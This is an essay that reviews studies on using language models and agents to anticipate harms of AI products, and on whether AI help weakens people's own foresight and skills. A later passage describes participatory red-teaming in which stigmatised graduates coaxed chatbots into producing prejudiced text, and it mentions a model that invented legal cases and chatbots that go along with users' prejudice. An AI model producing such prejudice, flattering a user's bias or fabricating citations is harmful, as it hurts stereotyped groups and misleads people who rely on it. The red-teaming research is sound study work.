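The leaders then added 19 risks of their own. One leader asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out. Others mentioned electronic waste, children grieving when a company discontinues a toy, and a backlash in some cultures against toys that interest girls in science. For the griefbot, they worried about people using sensitive data for blackmail, and about software taking over funeral arrangements from families and religious communities.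 For the death app, they added the risks of a grey market in drugs and of local governments using the platform to pressure vulnerable groups.

Some of the risks counted in this total were not entirely new. The agents had already listed coercion of vulnerable people for the death app and psychological crises when children lose access to the toy's AI. Experts with AI help had thought of underground assisted-dying services. But the agents' published list for the toy includes nothing like the case of a child who tells it about abuse. A toymaker could act on that risk before launch by deciding how the toy should respond.

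Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should provide breadth and experts judgement. They recommend full automation mainly for early exploration, and mixed methods where a list has to be both broad and realistic. This is a sensible starting point, but it understates what people contributed. The leaders found the abuse risk because the interviewers asked what was missing. A company that had asked them only to approve or reject the agents' entries would probably have missed that risk.

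### Was it a fair comparison?

The researchers told the agents to produce systemic consequences, then scored the lists partly on whether the risks were systemic. People worked through three rounds in a similar interface, but unless their instructions asked for systemic consequences just as explicitly, the agents had an advantage.

Wording may also have had a large effect on the ratings. One lay person wrote that "human support networks fail" because of chatbot companions, while an agent wrote that "traditional social support networks weaken globally". These are nearly the same idea, but only the second uses the word "globally", which signals that the risk is systemic. For the toy, a lay person predicted that "children will remain stupid", while an agent predicted that critical thinking would "decline systemically among youth". The researchers could have checked for this by rewriting all the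 risks in one style before anyone rated them.

Different experts also rated the two sets of risks. The 170 who scored the agents' risks never saw the ones people had written, which another 120 scored. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, but small differences in the scores could still come from differences between the raters. The seven leaders rated both sets, which is a better design, but they were a much smaller group.

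The biggest gap is that the comparison included no facilitated group. Defenders of structured human foresight recommend discussion among people with different backgrounds, but these participants each worked alone at a computer. Six psychologists working separately on a griefbot can't correct or build on one another's ideas. The result therefore shows that agents can outdo isolated people at listing society-wide risks, but not how they would compare with a good workshop.

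The choice of model, by contrast, probably led the study to underestimate what automation can now do. The researchers picked GPT-4.1 mini because it was about four times faster than GPT-5 and cost roughly 75 times less per run. It was a small model at the time, and much stronger ones have since appeared. In ten test runs each, GPT-5 produced an average of 122 consequences and GPT-4.1 mini 81. A current model might well give more specific and better-argued risks. But the models tested shared some weaknesses. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 all wrote mostly about social consequences and almost never about the environment.

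### What models left out compared with the news

In an older study, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) looked for such blind spots by using journalism as the standard. They collected 91,930 news articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries and used a language model to extract the technologies and any harmful effects. They then gave 514 descriptions of technologies to GPT-4 and to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and asked each model for one harmful effect per technology.

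They also trained GPT-3 and another version of Mistral-7B on examples from the news. The table compares the share of effects in five of their ten categories.

| Category | News | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on society, such as disinformation | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 41.8% |
| Economic effects | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 13.9% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 9.9% |
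| Problems of governing AI | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 6.4% |
| Difficulty of detecting AI-made content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |

GPT-4's answers focused far more than the news on jobs and privacy, and barely covered governance. They never mentioned the safety of autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, a subject that made up 1.2% of the news sample. Yet the raters found 99% of the answers very plausible, which shows that a list can be plausible item by item and still leave out whole subjects. Only 21% of the answers had enough detail.

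The test probably made the gaps look larger than they were. Each model could give only one effect per technology, so the results show only its first answer. GPT-4 might have mentioned governance often if it had been asked for ten effects. Some categories were also tiny, and the 1.9% for AI-made content is about ten examples. The model trained on news had an advantage because the test rewarded similarity to news. About 9% of that model's answers were not harmful effects.

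News coverage is a questionable standard because journalists choose stories that interest their readers. The study is now most useful as a warning that a model's first answer reflects its default tendencies, and as a reason to ask directly about neglected categories.

### Better-organised agents

The risks a model finds can depend on how researchers organise it as well as on how strong it is. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, argue that tools that prompt one model for a list tend to return familiar risks. In their method, a language model plays a few people connected with a product, such as a developer, a user and a regulator. The method prompts each of them to name others who are affected by the product or have influence over it, and adds those named as new agents.

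The program connects the agents in a network of close-knit groups with a few links between them, and agents pass ideas along these links. It ranks the results using each agent's betweenness centrality, which measures how often the shortest route between two other agents runs through it. Risks from agents that connect separate groups therefore rank higher. With the stress monitor, an agent for clinic managers might rank highly because it links therapists to insurers.

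For a chatbot companion, the network of agents raised the novelty of the risks by about 1.1 points on a five-point scale compared with asking a single model, and by 0.5 points compared with a simpler group of agents. Plausibility and severity did not fall. These comparisons are with other automated methods, so they don't show that the network finds risks better than people do.

A second experiment came closer to that question. Forty young chatbot users from non-Western countries formed 11 teams and ran Futures Wheels. Some teams began with risks that 45 AI practitioners had written in earlier workshops, and the others began with the network's list. The teams with the network's list identified more risks overall, and more systemic risks in particular. They also identified more human-computer interaction risks and more risks in a third category, which is labeled environmental in the paper's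 abstract but socioeconomic in its introduction.

This is fairly good evidence that agents can give a team a better starting list than practitioners can. But the practitioners had started with a blank page, and with only 11 teams, one or two lively ones could have influenced the result. The experiment also didn't include teams with no list. Zhou's group shares two researchers with Fröhling's, and the same laboratory produced ExploreGen, RiskRAG and the workshops by Govers and colleagues. Independent teams haven't yet repeated most of this work.

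### Newer models and car safety

Car engineers have something closer to an answer key, because they analyse hazards under an international standard and keep the results. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 of these analyses to test nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Every case involved a car producing drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby varied.

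In the first task, the models described what could happen and who was at risk. With a few worked examples in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. Wu and colleagues call the models' descriptions of the hazards plausible, but the best score for matching the engineers' chain of events was only 0.20. A typical error was leaving out a detail that affects the danger, such as a slippery surface or poor visibility.

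In the second task, the models graded each hazard. The standard grades hazards by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily a driver could control it. A fixed table converts these ratings into a safety level, which determines how strict the engineering requirements are. The models' best macro-F1 score for the safety level was 0.261. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare levels as much weight as common ones, so a model can't score well just by guessing the most common level.

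A simple set of hand-written rules scored 0.171, which beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning often made their results worse. The share of cases that the models wrongly placed in the lowest level rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

The study covers one fault in one industry, and engineers supplied all the reference answers, so a model could lose points for a reasonable answer that differed from theirs. Still, it suggests that even fairly recent models were much better at naming who could be hurt than at working out how dangerous a particular situation was.

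A comparison in cybersecurity had a similar result. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that models generally assigned lower levels of risk than human experts. One of the largest differences was over incomplete records of a company's equipment, which the experts rated as much riskier. Experts can exaggerate risks, so the difference doesn't prove that the models were wrong. But a company could get a milder assessment just by replacing human experts with models.

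The software around a model can also introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied an established hazard-analysis method to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. It identified dangers such as unlogged model calls, reports released with unresolved errors, and doctored product descriptions that steer the results. A tool could also combine output from different model versions without telling anyone, which would make it hard to know which model a company was relying on when it missed a harm.

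### What stronger models can and can't fix

Some of the faults found in these studies should shrink as models improve. A stronger model can avoid phrases like "societal inequalities deepen significantly", separate benefits from risks, and explain each step between a product and its effects. Better prompts may help just as much. For example, if agents ignore the environment, a developer can add an agent that covers only environmental risks.

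Many of the leaders' additions are also risks that people have already documented. Electronic waste is a well-known problem, and schools have written procedures for reporting child abuse. The leaders may have thought of these risks because of their experience, but a good model could plausibly find them in published text. The absence of 19 risks from GPT-4.1 mini's lists is therefore weak evidence that only a person could supply them.

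A lack of published evidence is a firmer limit. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that searching the literature for evidence works well for risks that researchers have studied, but poorly for those they have studied little. For example, no one knows whether griefbots will weaken families, and a more fluent argument won't resolve that uncertainty.

The hardest cases depend on facts that a few people know and have never written down. In Klein's premortem, the team member knew how long the algorithm would take on the laptops used in the field. In one of the car examples, the engineers described a downhill road, and the model was marked down for calling it straight. The printed scenario includes only the phrase "urban road", so the engineers may have known about the slope from information unavailable to the model.

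For the stress monitor, such a fact might be that the company bought its recordings of distress from a supplier who used actors. Actors tend to make distress visible, so the app would miss people who hide it. One engineer may know about the actors but not see what this means for suicidal patients. The use of actors could come out in a workshop if someone asked where the recordings came from. Once it is in the product description, a language model could probably work out the risk to those patients.

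## Whether automated help weakens people's own reflection

Zhao and colleagues worry that automatic detection makes people think less about harm. This worry combines four claims: people who start with an automatically generated list of risks think of fewer risks themselves, they don't examine the list carefully enough, they understand less about what causes each harm, and over time they get worse at foreseeing harms without help.

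Suppose a developer of the stress monitor receives a software-generated list of risks, including the risk to patients who hide distress. She accepts every entry, even a far-fetched one, and adds none of her own, so nobody mentions that the supplier of the recordings used actors. She orders more recordings from the same supplier, with the same flaw. Five years later, at another company, she can't assess a product without software to list the risks.

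Any of these could happen without the others. The evidence for each is different, and much of it comes from tasks such as writing essays and solving fraction problems.

### Do people think of fewer risks themselves?

Govers and colleagues designed an AI assistant for their workshops with the help of 28 people in five preliminary sessions. An early version posted its own ideas on the team's digital whiteboard every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version waited for the team to ask. While the team was thinking of effects, it offered hints and could suggest or refine ideas if the team wanted more. It grouped similar notes at the sorting stage and suggested remedies at the end. At any stage, it could bring up real incidents involving similar products.

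Teams had the assistant in five of the ten evaluation workshops. For the chatbot companion, the assisted teams produced 242 benefits, risks and remedies, 48% more than the other teams' 163. Raters found the assisted teams' risks slightly more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and their remedies slightly more effective (3.67 against 3.40). For the system that allocates donated kidneys, most ratings hardly differed, but the assisted teams' risks were rated more specific to the product and their remedies slightly more effective. The assisted teams also produced 138 ideas against 98, an increase of about 41% based on the totals in the paper's results table, though its text gives 22%.

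Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. That share seems to refer to the assisted teams. If so, people in those teams wrote at least 285 ideas themselves, compared with 261 in the unassisted teams, though some of the 285 probably built on the AI's hints. There is no sign here that people stopped contributing. The teams mostly used the assistant when they had run out of ideas or time, and one participant said nobody wanted to use it until they had come up with their own ideas.

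Tools like ExploreGen and RiskRAG, by contrast, supply a full list before anyone has started thinking. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested the effect of having AI from the start, though their task did not involve foreseeing the harms of AI. They asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company had contaminated the water and was offering a settlement in return for protection from lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay on whether to accept. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and some could use a chatbot for all or part of that time. The essay score mainly counted valid arguments and references to the documents.

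| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Starting with the chatbot helped people who were short of time, but among those with 30 minutes, people who started alone scored about a point higher. The overall reversal was statistically significant, though the differences between the individual 30-minute groups were not.

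Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments people made that the chatbot hadn't given them. Among people who never had the chatbot, those with 30 minutes made 2.10 more of these arguments on average than those with 10. Among people who had it throughout, the extra time added only 0.07. Even those who lost access after the first third, and then had 20 minutes alone, gained only 0.28. This is fairly good evidence that an early answer can narrow what people later think of.

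### Do they check the list less?

Researchers who study overreliance treat it as a behavior, separate from how people feel about the software. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of lawyers who filed a brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Anyone could have looked those cases up, but overreliance is harder to detect when there is no agreed right answer, as with a list of possible harms.

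Expertise doesn't fully protect people from being swayed by automated suggestions. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) describes an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which a language model suggested labels to experts annotating data. The experts worked more than twice as fast, but their decisions moved towards the model's, and they overlooked several rare but important concepts. If people respond to automatically generated lists of risks the same way, they will tend to miss unusual risks.

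In the water experiment, people who had 30 minutes and constant access to the chatbot correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for people without the chatbot. The effect was modest, and both groups were about equally good at judging whether a document was relevant.

People may also check less because they feel reassured. In Govers and colleagues' study, members of assisted teams who had assessed the chatbot companion expected to feel less anxious (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5) and more in control (2.89 against 2.04) if they were responsible for it. They were also more comfortable recommending it to a friend. There were no significant differences for the kidney system.

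The researchers count this as a benefit, and it may be one, since the assisted teams had also found more remedies. But these questions were about the chatbot companion, so they didn't measure whether people felt in charge of the session. It is also a little worrying that an exercise meant to find a product's dangers left people more at ease with it. Another participant said that, under pressure, team members became "less critical of what the tool said".

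### Privy: better assessments and uneasy users

In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people use AI suggestions about harm. Their tool, Privy, helps people without privacy expertise assess the privacy risks of AI products they plan to build.

| Step | What the user does | What the language model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Describes its purpose and the data it needs | Nothing |
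| Uses | Lists intended and unintended uses, and who would benefit from or exploit them | Four examples, with more on request |
| Capabilities | Summarises what the product can do and what it requires | A draft summary |
| Risks | Chooses from 12 types of privacy risk, explains how each could arise and whom it would affect, then rates and ranks them | An example of each type for this product |
| Remedies | Plans how to reduce each risk | Questions about the product |

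Privy then compiles the answers into a report. For comparison, the researchers made a worksheet with the same steps and 12 types of risk, but no language model. The worksheet had three general questions about remedies instead of Privy's tailored ones.

Twelve practitioners used each version, assigned at random. Each person assessed either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social media feature for choosing who sees a post. They had 25 minutes to describe three risks and 15 minutes to plan remedies. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports from 1 to 6 without knowing which version each person had used.

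| Experts' rating | With the language model | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are relevant | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| Risks are severe | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| Plan addresses the risks | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| Plan is specific to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| Plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The assessments were clearly better, but the ratings don't show how much of the thinking was the participants' own. Some participants accepted the suggestions unchanged, so the experts were partly rating text written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Everyone had to describe exactly three risks, so the study can't show whether the AI led people to think of fewer. Both groups also worked from a list of 12 types, so the study compares two kinds of help and has no unaided group.

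In interviews, some people who had used the language model were uneasy about it. One came up with ideas before reading the model's questions, to avoid creating "bias in my head". Another stopped to ask whether the report included the risks they had thought most important before seeing the suggestions. A third warned that less experienced colleagues might accept a suggestion after only a glance. The same person found it tiring to keep as many as a dozen suggested risks in mind. Others wanted more automation, especially for the remedies.

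Lee and colleagues conclude that language models improved the assessments but also "challenged practitioners' sense of agency". Their evidence for the loss of agency is much weaker than their evidence for the improvement. The two groups gave Privy similar ratings for preserving their autonomy and control, though with 12 people in each, the survey could have missed a moderate difference. In the interviews, people mostly described what they feared and how they guarded against it. Those who worried about bias were also the ones who paused to think first, so they may have been the least likely to disengage.

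### Do they understand the causes less?

A good remedy usually depends on knowing what causes the harm, but Privy's users could write a sensible plan by following hints in its questions. The language model based each question on a feature it had already come up with to reduce the risk. The higher ratings for remedies in Privy therefore may not mean that its users understood the risks better.

Studies of memory offer some indirect evidence. In the water experiment, people with 30 minutes and constant access to the chatbot recalled the main ideas of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people without it. But both groups did equally well at judging whether statements about the documents were true, so the people with the chatbot did not obviously understand less.

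*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) cites a trial in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model outperformed them. Similarly, a developer could have an excellent automated list of risks and reason no better about the product.

A whole team can lose understanding too. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses "cognitive debt" to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its own system. A team that files a generated list of harms without discussing it could lose its shared understanding of those harms in the same way. But none of these studies took away the AI's text and then asked developers to explain how a harm would occur.

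### Do they lose the skill?

The strongest evidence that AI help weakens later performance comes from school exercises. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone.

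The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated that gap. In a second experiment, which fixed the problem, the gap was smaller (71% against 77%) but still significant. People who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Since people chose how to use the AI, this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers lowered their scores. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so they show a short-term effect rather than the loss of a skill over years.

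In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people, mostly college students, as they wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no help. Participants wrote three 20-minute essays over four months (The Decoder, *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT*). The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. They also remained less engaged when they later wrote without ChatGPT, but only 18 people took part in that session. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that some of the results should be interpreted more cautiously. Weaker connectivity while using a tool may also just mean that the task was easier.

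*PAUSE* (2026) cites one longer analysis, which covers 3.2 million exercises in a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems it could solve, and they later did worse on that material in supervised tests. This is consistent with skill loss, although other things also changed in those years.

None of these studies involved foreseeing harms. The *Farsight* experiment did, and people named more harms unaided after using the tool, which suggests the opposite effect. This may be because a list of harms for one product can serve as examples for the next, while an answer to a fraction problem leaves the person nothing to do. But the result comes from a single use of the tool, so it is weak evidence about someone who has relied on one for a year.

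### Ways to keep people thinking

The simplest remedy is to think before consulting the AI. In the water experiment, people who had 30 minutes and got the chatbot only for the last ten scored as well as those who never had it, and their arguments were less one-sided. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer, and after consulting the chatbot they added about two arguments each in its favour. People who followed the same approach with only ten minutes in total scored worst, so it works only if people have enough time.

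Chen and Gero tested a chatbot that wouldn't reply until the user had drafted a tentative answer. In their study, 24 people wrote short paragraphs on topics such as nuclear power. Participants felt more ownership of the result than with an ordinary chatbot, by about one point on a five-point scale, but didn't remember it significantly better.

Another remedy is to have the AI only ask questions, never give answers. In the same study, this raised ownership from 2.00 to 4.25 and the share of their own text that people could recall from 38% to 78%, but writing took about six minutes instead of three. Writing without AI was quicker than writing with the questions, and led to more ownership and better recall. The researchers didn't grade the paragraphs, so it is unclear what benefit the questions had over working alone. Privy's questions and the discussions in Zhao and colleagues' trial did concern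 harms, but the researchers tested each only as part of a larger package.

A tool can also require people to justify what they accept. Privy's users had to rate the relevance and severity of each suggested risk before including it, but nobody tested the tool without this step. Research on "cognitive forcing", which makes people reason before they accept an AI's advice, is encouraging on average. De Jong cites a 2021 experiment in which cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but mainly among people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the people most inclined to accept a list without reading it may benefit least.

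People also find ways around such requirements. When Chen and Gero required requests to be at least 20 words long, one participant padded theirs with repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier answers. A developer who has to justify each risk could ask a language model to write the justifications. Even honest users may get so used to a prompt that they answer it without thinking. De Jong adds that people who reflect only when software prompts them may not be learning to reflect on their own.

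### The case for starting with a list

Defenders of automated lists can accept much of this and still think a list is better than the likely alternative, which is that many developers would not think about harm at all, like the data scientist who told Nahar and colleagues that the project raised no concerns. Even willing people find it hard to begin. One Privy participant described the blank page as the biggest hurdle, and the domain leaders in Fröhling and colleagues' study were relieved not to start from one.

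Recognising a risk is also easier than thinking of it. Another Privy participant said that surveillance and similar risks wouldn't have come to mind unaided, but added, "I know when I see them". Someone given a list of risks can spend more time deciding which ones matter and what to change.

The water experiment partly supports this argument. People with ten minutes did better when they had AI from the start, and a busy developer may have no more than that. But people with 30 minutes didn't seem to use the time they saved to exercise judgement. Those who had the chatbot from the start consulted few extra documents while writing, and those who had it throughout were worse at judging which sources to trust.

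Losing a skill also matters less if the tool that replaces it is dependable. Few people mind that calculators have weakened mental arithmetic. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that language models are not yet reliably correct across all the tasks people give them, and that critical thinking is the skill people need to notice a model's mistakes. The first point gets weaker as models improve. But there is no list of correct answers for harms, so a company can't easily tell when its software has become good enough for people to stop checking.

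### The missing experiment

None of the studies so far has compared an automated list, a structured exercise and AI prompts by testing what people can then do on their own. *Farsight* came closest, but none of its groups did a premortem or anything similar.

Researchers could recruit people who build health products and randomly assign them to spend an hour assessing the stress monitor in one of four ways. One group would edit an automated list, and another would hold a premortem without AI. A third would read an unfinished story about the app, then answer an AI's questions about what might happen next. A fourth would start with a blank page, to show whether any of the methods works better than none.

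The researchers would count the risks people added themselves. They could also plant a few implausible risks in the AI's material and see who rejected them. Then they would remove all the material and ask each person to explain how one harm arises and what they would change in the design.

A month later, everyone would assess a new product alone and without AI. It might be software that scores job applicants' video interviews. Like the stress monitor, this software treats a person's face and voice as evidence of their inner state, so it could mark down an applicant who grew up avoiding eye contact with strangers. Someone who remembers only that the stress monitor "misses patients who hide distress" may not make the connection, but someone who understood the cause should. An editor would put all the answers into the same style, and raters who didn't know which method each person had used would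 then score them.

The experiment would have to be much larger than most in this field. If lists weaken unaided foresight as much as AI weakened performance in Liu and colleagues' first fractions experiment, researchers would need nearly 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They would need almost 400 per group if the effect were as small as in the second experiment. The Privy study had 12 per group. Testing the premortem would require even more people, because team members influence one another's answers.

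Measuring the loss of skill would require participants to use their assigned method at work for months. As a simpler start, companies that already give developers automated lists could withhold the list for a random tenth of new products, record what the developers find without it, and then hand it over before any design decisions are final.

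## Who is harmed, and whose account counts

In most of the studies so far, experts, developers or the researchers judge the quality of the risks a method lists. The patient whose distress the stress monitor misses has no part in that judgment. A method can leave her out by omitting her from the people the app could harm, or by including her but describing the harm in words she wouldn't use. Even if it includes her and describes the harm as she would, she may still have no say over what the company does.

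A language model might list "patients who hide distress" among the people at risk, although nobody has asked such a patient anything. The developers would probably describe the harm as a low score, while the patient might say that she had finally gone for help and the therapist looked at a screen instead of at her. A company could interview her, quote her accurately in its impact assessment and still launch the app unchanged.

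### ECHO: students judge harms from other people's positions

Tantalaki and colleagues developed ECHO, a framework that links faults in an AI system to the harms those faults might cause different people, and applied it to disease diagnosis and hiring.

The researchers showed GPT-4 a list of people affected by loan software and asked for similar lists. For diagnosis, they kept a patient, marginalised patient groups, the developer and the healthcare institution. For hiring, they kept an applicant, marginalised applicant groups, the developer and the company. GPT-4's lists also included applicants' families, existing staff and trade unions, but the researchers dropped these to keep the survey manageable.

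ChatGPT-4 then wrote vignettes about five kinds of bias. In one, software trained mostly on data from men who went to elite universities screens CVs. In another, which closely resembles the stress monitor, a chatbot meant to help therapists notice depression and anxiety ends up deciding alone who gets therapy, and it misses patients who mask their symptoms.

The researchers recruited 251 students from two European universities, most of them aged 18 to 25 and studying computer science or a related subject. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student judged two vignettes, choosing up to two harms per question from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. The list left out societal harms, which are hard to trace to one design decision. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions.

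The researchers put the results into an ethical matrix for each field. They added a harm to a cell if at least half of the answers included it. If no harm reached that threshold, they used the most common answer and any near ties. The table shows two rows of the diagnosis matrix as columns.

| Bias | What goes wrong | Harms to the patient | Harms to the patient's social group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The data leave out some kinds of people | Diminished health and well-being (60%), opportunity loss (53%) | Stereotyping (67%) |
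| Measurement | The system relies on a poor proxy | Diminished health and well-being (63%) | Stereotyping (79%), denial of self-identification (63%) |
| Algorithmic | The model is too simple for the problem | Diminished health and well-being (80%) | Stereotyping (67%) |
| Evaluation | The developers test the system on a narrow sample | Diminished health and well-being (56%), opportunity loss (56%), loss of service or benefit (50%) | Alienation (44%) |
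| Deployment | People use the system for a job it wasn't built for | Diminished health and well-being (47%), alienation (42%) | Stereotyping (42%) |

The patient might describe her row like this: If the data leave out people like me, my health will suffer and I'll miss opportunities. If the system measures the wrong thing or is too simple, my health will suffer. If nobody tests it on people like me, I may lose my health, my opportunities and the service. If the clinic lets it work alone, my health may suffer and I'll feel shut out.

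The last of these is the most useful for the stress monitor. A developer who thinks only about wrong scores could easily miss the feeling of being shut out. The students chose it more often for the therapy chatbot than for most of the other faults. However, the "I" in this row refers to a student imagining herself as a patient.

### How much the matrices can support

Each vignette drew only about 16 responses, so "60%" means roughly ten people, and one different answer would move the figure by about six points.

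For each of the eight roles, Tantalaki and colleagues tested whether the mix of harms differed between the five biases. Only the result for marginalised patient groups was clearly significant (p = 0.001). Four others had p-values between 0.07 and 0.10, which met the researchers' screening threshold of 0.10 but not the usual 0.05. Chance would not normally produce five results out of eight under 0.10, so the students probably weren't choosing at random. But the test works poorly when many cells are nearly empty, as they were here, and it assumes independent answers, although each student could give several.

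The researchers then checked about 200 individual pairs of bias and harm and found 23 that came up unusually often. Around ten would be expected to do so by chance. One of the 23 links unrepresentative hiring data with technology-facilitated violence against developers, and it is based on two answers. The researchers acknowledge that some students chose violence when the vignette contained none.

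The fixed list also limited what the students could express. For four of the five biases, students chose "diminished health and well-being" as a harm to the healthcare institution in at least half of the answers. The researchers interpret this as damage to its reputation, which isn't on Shelby and colleagues' list, so the students presumably picked the nearest option. The same could happen with a harm to patients and go unnoticed, because the answer would look sensible.

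The clearest statistical result, which concerns marginalised patients, is also the furthest removed from the people it describes. Marginalised groups had no vignettes of their own. Students who had just answered as a patient got an extra question about the patient's social group, so the result shows what mostly young, technically trained students expect to happen to marginalised patients. The researchers accept that students can't replace people with direct experience, though many of the students will have been patients or applied for jobs.

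ECHO doesn't show whether a language model would give the same account as people, because the researchers pooled ChatGPT-4's answers with the students' and say that comparing them was beyond the study's scope. With one vote in about 16, the model had little influence on most cells, though it could have changed the result in a close one. Even with its answers separated, a single response per question wouldn't show how much they vary, and ChatGPT-4 was judging vignettes it had written.

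### Letting people describe harms themselves

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let 295 people in the US write their own answers. Participants imagined a tool much like today's generative AI and a far more capable version five to ten years later. They listed tasks for both and chose the one that AI would change most. They described what could happen if someone misused the technology or if it worked badly, and who would suffer. Then they imagined that nobody ever built the technology, and finally decided whether anyone should build it.

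About 35% of participants mentioned social or psychological harms from misuse, such as manipulation and misinformation. For technology that worked badly, 34% mentioned economic harms and 30% physical ones. The participants' list and an expert taxonomy could not replace each other. Participants said more about distrust, including patients losing faith in doctors, but less about environmental harms and the people who label training data.

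In the end, 83% said someone should develop the use they had chosen. The best predictor of that answer was how much harm they expected if the use were *not* developed, which an exercise limited to the harms of developing it would not measure. For example, a patient who has waited months for therapy may dislike the stress monitor but still prefer it to having no therapist.

Although people answered in their own words, other people chose the categories used to analyze their answers. The researchers sorted about a quarter of the answers by hand and had GPT-4 sort the rest. GPT-4's agreement with the human coders ranged from moderate to very good, depending on the question.

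The choice of participants can also change the verdict. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 197 people about ten possible uses. Converted to percentages, its averages show that about 38% wanted someone to develop an AI primary school teacher, 67% an AI that gives medical advice before a consultation, and 83% an AI for IT support. Among the 100 people who judged professional uses such as the teacher, support was about 24 percentage points lower among women and other non-male participants than among men, after adjusting for other characteristics, so a company could get a more favourable answer just by recruiting more men. Support was also about 18 points lower among people who often experienced discrimination, though with so few people this is a rough estimate.

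### Testing a model for prejudice against yourself

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, gave people a more active part. They asked 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul to red-team a chatbot, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave in order to find its faults. Many South Koreans consider people from these universities less able, a prejudice that can keep them out of jobs and affect whom they marry. For 45 minutes, the participants tried to get ChatGPT or a similar product to produce text expressing this prejudice, often drawing on situations they had lived through or feared.

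Participants judged that they had succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts and failed in 16, and couldn't decide about the rest. The most common fault in the answers was assuming that these graduates were inferior. Some answers added prejudices that the participant hadn't mentioned. Others presented discrimination as unavoidable and advised people to overcome it by their own efforts. Participants consistently called such answers harmful, but an outsider might well have accepted them as realistic and encouraging.

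The study didn't include outsiders for comparison, so it can't show that the participants found more than other testers would have. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did.

Participants said they had learned how readily a chatbot goes along with a user's prejudice. Several had relied on these products without much thought and now planned to be more critical. Many were proud of contributing, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time.

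But the work hurt participants. Their distress and negative feelings rose sharply, and they became more conscious of stigma and felt worse about their group's standing, though their self-esteem as individuals didn't change significantly. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Another participant said that when the AI speaks, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Even a participant who never got a discriminatory answer felt ashamed of having tried to make the chatbot call people like him inferior.

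All this happened despite careful precautions. The researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and they watched for distress during the session. Anyone could stop and still receive full pay, and everyone had a break, a debriefing and information about free counselling. The researchers did not follow up with participants, so we don't know how long the effects lasted. Participants had named and described the harm themselves, but the procedure did not require the companies behind these products to respond.

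### How well simulated participants match real people

A language model told to answer as a graduate of a regional university, or as a patient who hides distress, feels no shame, doesn't need counselling and is cheap to use. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) note in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that a survey costing thousands of dollars and taking months can in principle be approximated in minutes. A company could question a thousand simulated patients in a morning, including kinds of people it would struggle to recruit.

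Some evidence suggests that this can work. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, reports that models can reliably simulate some human responses. It also lists known problems, including that models tend to exaggerate majority views and that small changes to the prompt can greatly change their output.

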